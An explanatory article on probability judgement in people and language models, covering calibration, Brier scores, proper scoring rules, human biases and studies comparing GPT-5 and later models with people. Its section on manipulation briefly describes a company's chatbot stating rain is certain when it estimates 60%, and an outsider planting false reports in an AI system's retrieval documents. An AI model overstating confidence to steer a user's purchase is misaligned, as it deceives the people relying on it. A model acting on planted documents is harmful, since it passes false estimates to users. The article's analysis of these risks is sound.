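# Probability judgement in humans and AI systems, and how the difference can be used to manipulate

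## What makes a probability judgement good?

A probability judgement is a person's or machine's estimate of how likely something is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage from 0% to 100%. Doctors, investors and weather forecasters have long made these estimates. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too, on almost any question a user types. Meteorologists and psychologists developed most of the tools for assessing probability judgements decades before language models existed, and the tools work on both human and AI judgements. When two parties assign different probabilities to the same event, one may be able to profit from the other's mistake or cause that mistake.

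Suppose a woman is organising an outdoor concert and must decide tonight whether to hire a marquee for £700. If it rains and she has no marquee, she will have to refund £1,000 in tickets, so hiring one saves money on average only if the chance of rain is above 70%. She puts the chance at 25%, and an AI system puts it at 90%. Her estimate implies that she shouldn't hire the marquee, but the system's implies that she should.

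Tomorrow's weather will not show who was right, because either number is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the research, gives the example of a statement assigned a probability of 0.7. If the statement turns out to be false, that alone does not invalidate the 0.7. But if someone assigns 0.7 to many statements and few turn out to be true, that does invalidate the judgements. So the organiser needs a record of past forecasts and some idea of what to look for in it.

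### Calibration, resolution and coherence

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, of which seven are right. A forecaster is overconfident if only 70% of the things they call 80% likely happen, and underconfident if 95% do.

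Calibration is easy to achieve, though, and doesn't by itself make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and is right about those rates, is no better calibrated but far more useful, because the forecasts help tell wet days from dry ones. This quality is called resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that do not. Forecasts can have resolution without calibration. If someone gives a 10% chance of rain before every wet day and 90% before every dry one, the forecasts are badly wrong every day, but anybody who noticed the pattern could use them to predict rain perfectly.

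A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that, when asked about the same claim in two ways, puts the chance that the evidence supports the claim at 0.7 and the chance that it does not at 0.6. A person who bets by those numbers will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is supported, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends £1.30 to receive £1 and loses 30p either way. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

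Li and colleagues used this rule and related ones to build a test for AI systems. For a case with three possible labels, they check that the three probabilities sum to 1, that "A or B" gets the same probability as "not C", and that the system gives a label the same probability in a yes/no question as in a multiple-choice question. The test needs no answer key, so it cannot detect a system whose probabilities are consistent but wrong. For example, a forecaster in a desert who gives 90% for rain and 10% for no rain every day is coherent.

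A forecaster can also be calibrated on each phrasing of a question and still be incoherent, because its answers to the different phrasings don't agree. In the town where it rains on half the days, a system might give a 50% chance of rain every morning. Asked instead for the chance that it will stay dry, the same system might give 100% on the days that stay dry and 0% on the others. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, but the two answers add up to 150% on every dry day and 50% on every wet day, when they should always add up to 100%.

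### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose the organiser has logged ten earlier days, four of them wet. The AI system gave a 90% chance of rain on five days, and it rained on three of them. It gave 20% on the other five, and it rained on one. The organiser gave 50% on six days, and it rained on three. She gave 25% on the other four, and it rained on one.

The standard summary of such a log is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. In its modern form it is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

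BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For the AI system, the three wet days at 90% add 0.01 each and the two dry days at 90% add 0.81 each. The wet day at 20% adds 0.64, and the four dry days at 20% add 0.04 each. Dividing the total of 2.45 by the ten days gives a score of 0.245.

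One number hides why the score is what it is. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into parts. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of probability pₖ, and the event happened in a fraction fₖ of them. Write b for the base rate, the frequency of the event over all N cases. Then

BS = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

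The first term measures miscalibration and is 0 for a calibrated forecaster. The middle term is resolution, and more of it is better because it lowers the score. The last term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty in the weather itself, which no forecaster can change.

Research on AI systems more often uses the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence:

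ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − pₖ|

For the AI system, that is half of |0.6 − 0.9| plus half of |0.2 − 0.2|, or 0.15. The table compares the system's results with those of the organiser, those of someone who says 40% every day, and those of the system's own forecasts with each 90% replaced by 60%.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, as stated | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.15 |
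| Organiser | 0 | 0.015 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| AI system, 90% read as 60% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0 |

The system separates wet days from dry ones better than the organiser does, but it scores worse than she does, and even slightly worse than someone who always gives the base rate. This is entirely because it gives a 90% chance of rain on days when it rained 60% of the time. Once she reads 90% as 60%, the system has the best score. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a reading along these lines, in which miscalibration is how much the correction improves the score (0.245 − 0.200) and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate (0.240 − 0.200). The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert add that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve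 resolution. A log can therefore be used to correct the system's numbers, but not to supply signs of rain that the organiser missed in the sky.

The system's 90% for tomorrow should therefore be read as about 60%, which is below the 70% at which a marquee is worth the money. If she took the better-informed forecaster's figure at face value, she would spend £700 to avoid an expected loss of £600. Ten days is a short record, though, and a forecaster whose 90%s were exactly right would still see three or fewer wet days out of five about one time in twelve.

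The ECE column also shows that a low calibration error is weak evidence of quality, because three quite different sets of forecasts get a perfect 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question, and that this does not work with the Brier score. ECE also depends on the choice of groups. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice exam differed by up to about a relative 13% between 10 groups and 20, because the model's stated confidences cluster at a few values such as 95 and 100.

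Murphy's split has a related weakness: it is exact only when every forecast in a group has the same stated probability. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe applied it to 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature. When the forecasts were sorted into only a few broad groups, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true score.

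Pursuing calibration alone can make probability judgements worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a correction method for image classifiers, programs that give each picture a probability for every label on a list. The method replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar past ones, and an earlier study had praised its very low calibration error. Resin confirmed the low error, but found that the Brier score more than doubled. The share of wrong labels rose from about 5% to 11% on a set of pictures with ten labels, and from about 23% to 52% with a hundred labels. A researcher who looked only at calibration error would still have picked this method, even though a gentler one in the same study improved calibration without reducing resolution.

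### Why the honest report is the best one

Brier partly wanted to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Under many scoring schemes, forecasters do better by reporting something other than what they believe. Proper scoring rules remove this incentive. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q cannot lower the expected penalty by reporting any other number, and strictly proper if q is the only report that minimises that penalty.

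The Brier score passes. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only one part of the expected penalty, the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero when p = q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

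Common tests of language models lack this property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work showing that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is always the better strategy. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Propriety has two limits. The choice of rule still matters, because different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel observe. The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, but a marquee company that earns £700 whenever the organiser hires can also gain from a forecast that persuades the organiser to hire.

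### The chance of an event and confidence in an answer

Lichtenstein and colleagues use absinthe to illustrate two ways of asking for a probability. One is to ask how probable it is that absinthe is a precious stone, and any answer from 0 to 1 makes sense. The other is to ask whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then how likely the chosen answer is to be correct. In that case, a sensible probability is at least 0.5.

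The same arithmetic applies to answers with stated confidence, but the parts of the score mean different things. If we rewrite the AI system's rain forecasts as answers, 90% becomes "rain" with 90% confidence, and 20% becomes "no rain" with 80% confidence. The system was right on seven days out of ten, at an average confidence of 85%. Its overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus average accuracy, is 15 percentage points. The Brier score is still 0.245 and miscalibration is still 0.045, but resolution drops from 0.040 to 0.010 and the uncertainty term from 0.240 to 0.210. Lichtenstein and colleagues explain that in this format the uncertainty term reflects how good the forecaster is at picking the right answer. Resolution now measures how well the forecaster can tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, rather than wet days from dry ones.

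Studies of language models often measure the models' confidence in their answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. These figures show how closely the models' confidence matched their accuracy, but not how well the same models would forecast an election.

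A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities that the model computes internally for each piece of text, the confidence that it puts into words, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model may be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another. Users normally see only the text, so they have to rely on stated confidence, meaning the probability or the words of certainty that come with an answer.

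### Manipulation and its four routes

Manipulation is influence that works through a person's errors or through withheld information, for ends the person would not accept if they saw how it worked. A friend who shows the organiser her own log, so that she starts to read 90% as 60%, has changed her mind without manipulating her. An overconfident system that nobody is steering may cost her £700 through error rather than manipulation. A sender (the party that issues a forecast) can manipulate a receiver (the party that acts on it) even with a true statement, by withholding something the receiver would have wanted to know.

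A manipulator can use a difference between a person's and an AI system's probabilities in four ways: by exploiting the person's own errors, swaying them with stated confidence, misleading them while staying calibrated, or corrupting the AI system's estimate.

Exploiting someone's errors about probability requires more accurate probabilities than theirs and some idea of where they go wrong. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5% and an insurer offers £1,000 of cover, worth £50 on average. If the organiser tends to overestimate small chances, she may gladly pay £120 without the insurer telling any lies. People also knowingly pay more than the average value of insurance to avoid a loss they could not bear, so the price alone does not prove manipulation. The sale is manipulative if it depends on her mistake about the odds and she would refuse if she realised this.

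Stated confidence can sway her even if she had no view of her own. A marquee company's chatbot might estimate a 60% chance of rain but write that rain is certain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite experiments in which people trusted a model more when it appeared more confident, which makes them likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant.

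A sender can also mislead with percentages that all come true at their stated rates, by choosing which differences between days to reveal and which to hide. The organiser's log would still pass a calibration check, because the check compares the forecasts she received with what happened, and the log doesn't include the sharper forecasts that the sender kept back.

An outsider can corrupt the estimate without ever dealing with the organiser. Many AI systems use retrieval, which means they search for documents such as news articles and read them before answering. Someone who plants a false weather report among those documents can shift the estimate the organiser receives, even though neither she nor the system's developer wanted this. The system's long record of good calibration offers her little protection, because it dates from before the tampering.

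## How do people misjudge probabilities?

An insurer who hopes to profit from the concert organiser's errors has to know which way she errs and whether she will do so again. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts, neglect how common a thing is when judging how likely it is, state more confidence in their answers than their accuracy warrants, and choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Researchers still disagree about what causes these errors and how much of each comes from the way experimenters ask the question.

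### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more likely than one of the events in it. The best-known demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

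Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the combination as more probable. They asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the combination. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy.

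Knowledge of the subject didn't help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked a typical symptom combined with a rare one, such as shortness of breath with partial paralysis, as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood each symptom as one of possibly several.

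People also make this error when forecasting. At a 1982 conference, one group of mostly professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. Adding the invasion could not make the event more likely, but it gave the suspension a cause, which made the story more believable.

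Later experiments have mostly found lower rates than 85%. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) repeated the Linda experiment with small payments for correct answers and found far fewer errors, and fewer still when people could discuss the question in groups of three. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviewed other re-tests and put the rate at 10% to 50% when people bet or choose among clearer options, and at 20% to 40% when the question asks how many people out of a group fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that counting reduces the error. In a question about heart attacks among men of different ages, 65% of students committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100.

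### Neglect of base rates

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants believed that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and others that 30 were. Without a sketch, they correctly put the chance that a person was an engineer at 70% and 30%. Then they read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, well liked by his colleagues. This description fits an engineer and a lawyer equally well, so the answers should have stayed at the base rates of 70% and 30%, but both groups said about 50%.

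The same neglect can distort the reading of a medical test. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

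The answer is about 8%, because cancer is so rare that false positives outnumber true positives by about twelve to one. The physician David Eddy gave a nearly identical problem to an informal sample of doctors and reported in 1982 that about 95 out of 100 answered around 75%. They seem to have confused the chance that someone with cancer tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive has cancer.

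Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the difficulty of such problems comes from stating them in percentages. They restated the problems in natural frequencies, which are counts like those a doctor would collect by seeing patients one after another. For example, out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide 8 by 103. In their experiment, 16% of answers followed Bayes' rule when the problems used percentages, compared with 46% when they used counts.

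Gigerenzer argued that many of the best-known biases disappear when problems are stated in frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the dispute and sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme, but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. Later evidence fits that view, because frequencies help a lot but most people still get the wrong answer. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 articles in 2017 and found that about 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with percentages and about 24% with natural frequencies.

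### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

Researchers usually test overconfidence with two-answer questions like the one about absinthe, asking people to state their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%. People are typically right about 60% of the time when they say they are 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they say 90% (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In some studies, people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain, and they trusted those answers enough to risk money on them.

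Overconfidence also grows with difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that people were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and many took it as a sign of how the mind handles evidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that most of it is an artefact of measurement.

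Part of their argument is that the scale runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets half the answers right cannot appear underconfident, and someone who gets them all right cannot appear overconfident. A person who spreads their confidence ratings evenly along the scale, however hard the questions are, will always average 75%. They will look overconfident whenever they score below 75% and underconfident whenever they score above it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw overconfidence change to underconfidence at this same score.

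Luck has a similar effect. Suppose four people each know enough to get 75% of such questions right, and each says 75%. On one quiz, two happen to score 80% and two 70%. The lucky pair look underconfident by five points and the unlucky pair overconfident by five, though nobody has misjudged anything. On another quiz, their scores would tend to be closer to 75%, an example of regression to the mean. In data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence rose by about 6 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for the scale and for luck, the rise was about 2 points, which they could not reliably distinguish from zero. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) later demonstrated mathematically that all types of judges show the effect in almost all realistic situations, so finding it reveals little about how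 a person thinks.

The choice of questions can also make people look more overconfident, because quiz writers like surprising facts, which sensible reasoning gets wrong. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 groups of people who answered questions that researchers had picked with 35 groups who answered questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the picked questions and 1 point on the random ones. Difficulty explains only some of this difference. Among sets on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still 10 points for picked questions and 5 for random ones.

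When people are right only 75% of the time they say they are 90% sure, the cause may be a flaw in reasoning or a statistical artefact. The difference may not matter to someone exploiting their stated confidence, because the number is wrong either way. The selection of questions is more worrying, because people whose confidence is about right on the questions they meet in everyday life can be badly overconfident on questions that somebody else has picked.

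### Probability weighting

In all the errors so far, people get a probability wrong. Probability weighting occurs even when they know it exactly. In an experiment published in 1992, Tversky and Kahneman gave 25 graduate students a series of choices between gambles with stated odds and sums of money for certain. The typical student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, when it is worth $5 on average, and a 95% chance of $100 at $78, when it is worth $95. Tversky and Kahneman described such choices with a formula for the weight w(p) that a person gives to an outcome of probability p:

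w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Their estimate for gains was g = 0.61, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight in the choice |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 91% |

People give an outcome more weight than its probability when that probability is below about 34%, and less when it is above. The weight changes fastest near 0 and 100%. An increase in probability from 0 to 1% adds 5.5 points of weight and an increase from 99% to 100% adds 9 points, while an increase from 50% to 51% adds only half a point. This may be why people pay so much for a lottery ticket, or to eliminate a small remaining risk.

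The weights describe choices, not beliefs, and this affects how one might protect people. Accurate odds would help an organiser who thinks a 5% chance of rain is 13%, but not one who knows it is 5% and still chooses as if it were 13%. The underlying pattern has held up well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results replicated, though some effects were weaker. The exact value of g varies across studies and people.

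### Heuristics, noise or small samples?

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect to heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. People judge how much Linda resembles a bank teller instead of working out how probable it is that she is one. Adding "feminist" improves the resemblance, so the combination seems more likely. On this account, the error depends on what the description says, so whoever writes it can push the error in a chosen direction. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the character sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

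Costello and Watts proposed instead that people's underlying beliefs obey the rules of probability, and that random errors creep in as they consult their memories. Suppose the organiser remembers 100 spring days, 10 of them wet, and misremembers each day with probability d = 0.25. She correctly recalls 7.5 of the wet days on average, but also recalls 22.5 of the 90 dry days as wet. Her estimate of the chance of rain averages 30% instead of 10%. In general,

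average estimate = (1 − 2d)p + d

Random errors bias estimates towards 50% on average, so people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. If someone estimated the chances of drizzle, showers and storms separately, each estimate would be pushed up, and the three would add up to more than the same person's estimate for rain as a whole. Errors can also make a combination of events look more likely than one of those events alone when the true probabilities are close.

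By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. The model predicts that people's estimates of all four terms are biased, but that the biases cancel on average because two terms are added and two subtracted. Costello and Watts tested this on estimates of Irish weather by 83 people, who committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. The sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, sums that should leave one unit of bias averaged between 22.5 and 26.5, and sums that should leave two units averaged about 49 and 53. This pattern would be hard to explain if people used unrelated shortcuts for each question. However, the first sum averaged −3.9 in the second experiment, a small departure from zero that the simplest version of the model doesn't explain.

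Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, obtain nearly the same predictions without faulty memory. They suppose that people recall or imagine a few cases and count how often the event occurs. A person who has seen one throw at a coconut, which hit, should not conclude that every throw hits. It makes sense to start from a mild assumption about what probabilities are usually like and adjust it. If the event occurs in S of N imagined cases, the estimate is

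estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the starting assumption. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives two-thirds rather than certainty. With β = 1 and two imagined cases, the average estimate is the same as with Costello and Watts's error rate of 0.25, so a true 10% again comes out at 30%. Zhu and colleagues regard this pull towards the middle as a sensible correction for having so few cases to go on. It makes the estimates less coherent but more accurate on average.

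The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty. Zhu and colleagues found in two experiments that the sampler fitted people's average answers better. The models also imply different remedies. According to the sampler, people become less biased as they consider more cases, which they may do when the stakes are high. According to the noise model, recalling more memories makes their answers vary less, but the average stays just as wrong unless the memories become more reliable.

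The noise account has difficulty explaining the Linda problem. In the simplest version of the model, the conjunction fallacy can't occur more than half the time, because it is most likely when the two probabilities are equal, and noise is then as likely to favour one as the other. Costello and Watts answer that the 85% rate is artificially high and that better-controlled studies find about 50% or less. A later version of the model allows more noise in combinations than in single events, so the rate can exceed half. But Crupi and Tentori (2016) dispute that noise can account for the fallacy, and the near-absence of errors without Linda's character sketch suggests that resemblance also contributes. In the noise model's favour, *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) reports four more experiments in which it predicted people's departures from the rules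 of probability better than a rival model based on the mathematics of quantum theory.

I don't think a single explanation accounts for all of this evidence. Noise or small samples explain everyday estimates of frequency well, and judging by resemblance seems to add a further error when a question comes with a good story.

A manipulator needs different tactics for the two kinds of error. They can use a vivid story to push someone's estimate up or down. Noise makes any single answer hard to predict, but it pulls answers towards 50% on average, so a manipulator who deals with many people can rely on that pull.

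### When the direction of the error changes

Overconfidence pushes stated probabilities away from 50%, while noise pulls them towards it. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that both can appear in the same data. Suppose the organiser's forecasts scatter at random around the true chance of rain. The days on which she says 90% include some when the true chance was lower, so it rains on fewer than 90% of them and she looks overconfident. But on days when the true chance was 90%, her errors have more room to go down than up, so her average forecast is below 90% and she looks too cautious.

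People also differ from one another. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, analysed an experiment in which 11 people watched red and green rings come out of a virtual box and kept estimating the chance that the next would be green. The mix of rings changed from time to time without warning, and accurate estimates earned more money. Each person saw 10,000 rings. The median estimate of the whole group tracked the true probability closely, but this was because the biases of different people cancelled out. Khaw and colleagues described each person's reported probability R by comparing it with B, the best estimate that anyone could have made from the same rings:

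log(R / (1 − R)) = a + c · log(B / (1 − B)) + noise

A person with a = 0 and c = 1 is unbiased. With a still at 0, someone whose evidence justifies a probability of 90% would estimate 75% if c is 0.5, and 96% if c is 1.5. Some participants leaned towards the middle and others towards the extremes, and they kept their biases despite long practice. Eleven people are too few to show how common each type is. Still, an insurer who assumed everybody overestimates small risks would misjudge some customers. An insurer with a long record of a customer's estimates could learn that customer's bias.

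Even probability weighting can reverse when people learn the odds by trying a gamble repeatedly instead of reading them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people then tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. One reason is that a short run of tries often contains no rare outcomes. The organiser might therefore overpay for storm cover after reading about the risk, but decline it if she is judging from experience and has never seen a storm.

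### Training and selection

Some people judge probabilities well. Weather forecasters who have years of practice at stating probabilities, and who find out the next day whether it rained, are usually well calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that training improved people's calibration, but the improvement carried over to only some other tasks. About a third of their participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

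The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world affairs, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. Selecting the best forecasters improved scores more than training did. Each year the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues selected roughly the top 2% as superforecasters, who had better calibration and resolution than the other participants.

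A group chosen for its high scores will include some lucky people, so one would expect many to score lower the following year. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If scores had been pure luck, only about 2% would have done so. At a conference panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock attributed their success to the habits of thinking in probabilities, updating as evidence arrives and committing to specific numbers, rather than to inside knowledge.

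Tetlock also explained why such habits are rare among prominent experts. An expert with a high reputation has little to gain from a precise forecast, and a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so nobody can show that the expert was wrong. In tournaments, forecasters are rewarded for precision and find out how they did. Someone who buys insurance for one concert a year gets almost no feedback, so they may never learn whether the price reflected the risk.

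## Are language models more coherent and better calibrated than people?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and early models often repeated people's mistakes about probability. When Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the Linda problem to OpenAI's GPT-3, it committed the conjunction fallacy. Newer models follow the rules of probability far better than people on some tasks, but they lose part of this advantage when related questions come one at a time. How well their confidence matches their accuracy varies much more, between models and between easy and hard questions.

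### The same election questions for people and GPT-5

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked Americans to each estimate 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, alone or in combination. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. They ran the task 553 times, each time telling the model to answer as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the original participants, and as if the election result were still unknown.

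They counted conjunction fallacies and also disjunction fallacies, in which someone rates "A or B" as less likely than at least one of the two events. A fallacy is double if someone rates "A and B" as likelier than each event alone, or "A or B" as less likely than each event alone. People who think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller usually commit only a single fallacy, because they still rate "feminist" as likelier than "feminist bank teller".

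| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judgements with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those fallacies that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" judgements with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those fallacies that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the sum for an event and its negation | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum for four combined outcomes | 1.250 | 0.001 |

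To test an event and its negation, the researchers added the probability that Trump would win a state to the probability that Biden would. GPT-5's answers almost always summed to 100%, while people's sums were off by about 25 percentage points. The researchers also added the probabilities of four combined outcomes, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, only Ohio, only Missouri, or neither. People's totals for these were off by 125 points on average, so many of the totals must have been far above 100%.

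GPT-5 rated Trump's chances 82 points above Biden's in Missouri and 39 points below them in Michigan, so its coherence did not come from giving noncommittal answers. Knowledge of the real result doesn't seem to explain it either, because the rates of conjunction and disjunction fallacies fell further, to 12.9% and 14.7%, when Imannezhad and colleagues changed the questions to the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates.

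However, GPT-5 may have been more consistent because it had access to its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave the second of its figures for Trump and Biden in Ohio, it had access to the first. People also answered these questions in one block and still contradicted themselves. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 keeps its answers consistent when it has access to them, but not that it would do so in separate conversations.

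GPT-5's simulated participants with larger conjunction errors also had larger disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues note that an early model of judgement based on quantum mathematics predicts such a link, but add that it might arise only because GPT-5 made so few errors. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 makes the probabilities of opposite outcomes sum to 100%. Suppose a model that does this gives Biden a 30% chance of winning Ohio and a 35% chance of winning both Ohio and Missouri, which is a conjunction fallacy. It must then give Trump a 70% chance of winning Ohio but only a 65% chance of winning Ohio or Missouri, which is a disjunction fallacy of the same size.

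### When the questions come separately

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some problems resembled the breast cancer test and clearly stated the base rate and the test's accuracy. Most people get such problems wrong, but the models came so close to the right answers in a first round that Jhang dropped the planned formal tests for neglect of base rates. The models' advantage may depend on this clear layout. In a pilot with only four problems told as stories, two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B, missed the right answer by an average of 11 and 30 points respectively.

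Jhang also wrote new versions of the Linda problem. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a bird guide, and the model estimates the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Jhang measured how far the probability of the combination exceeded that of its less likely part. This difference was 2 to 3 points higher when the model rated each statement in a separate conversation than when it rated them all together. The shift is small, but it suggests that some of the models' coherence comes from seeing related statements side by side.

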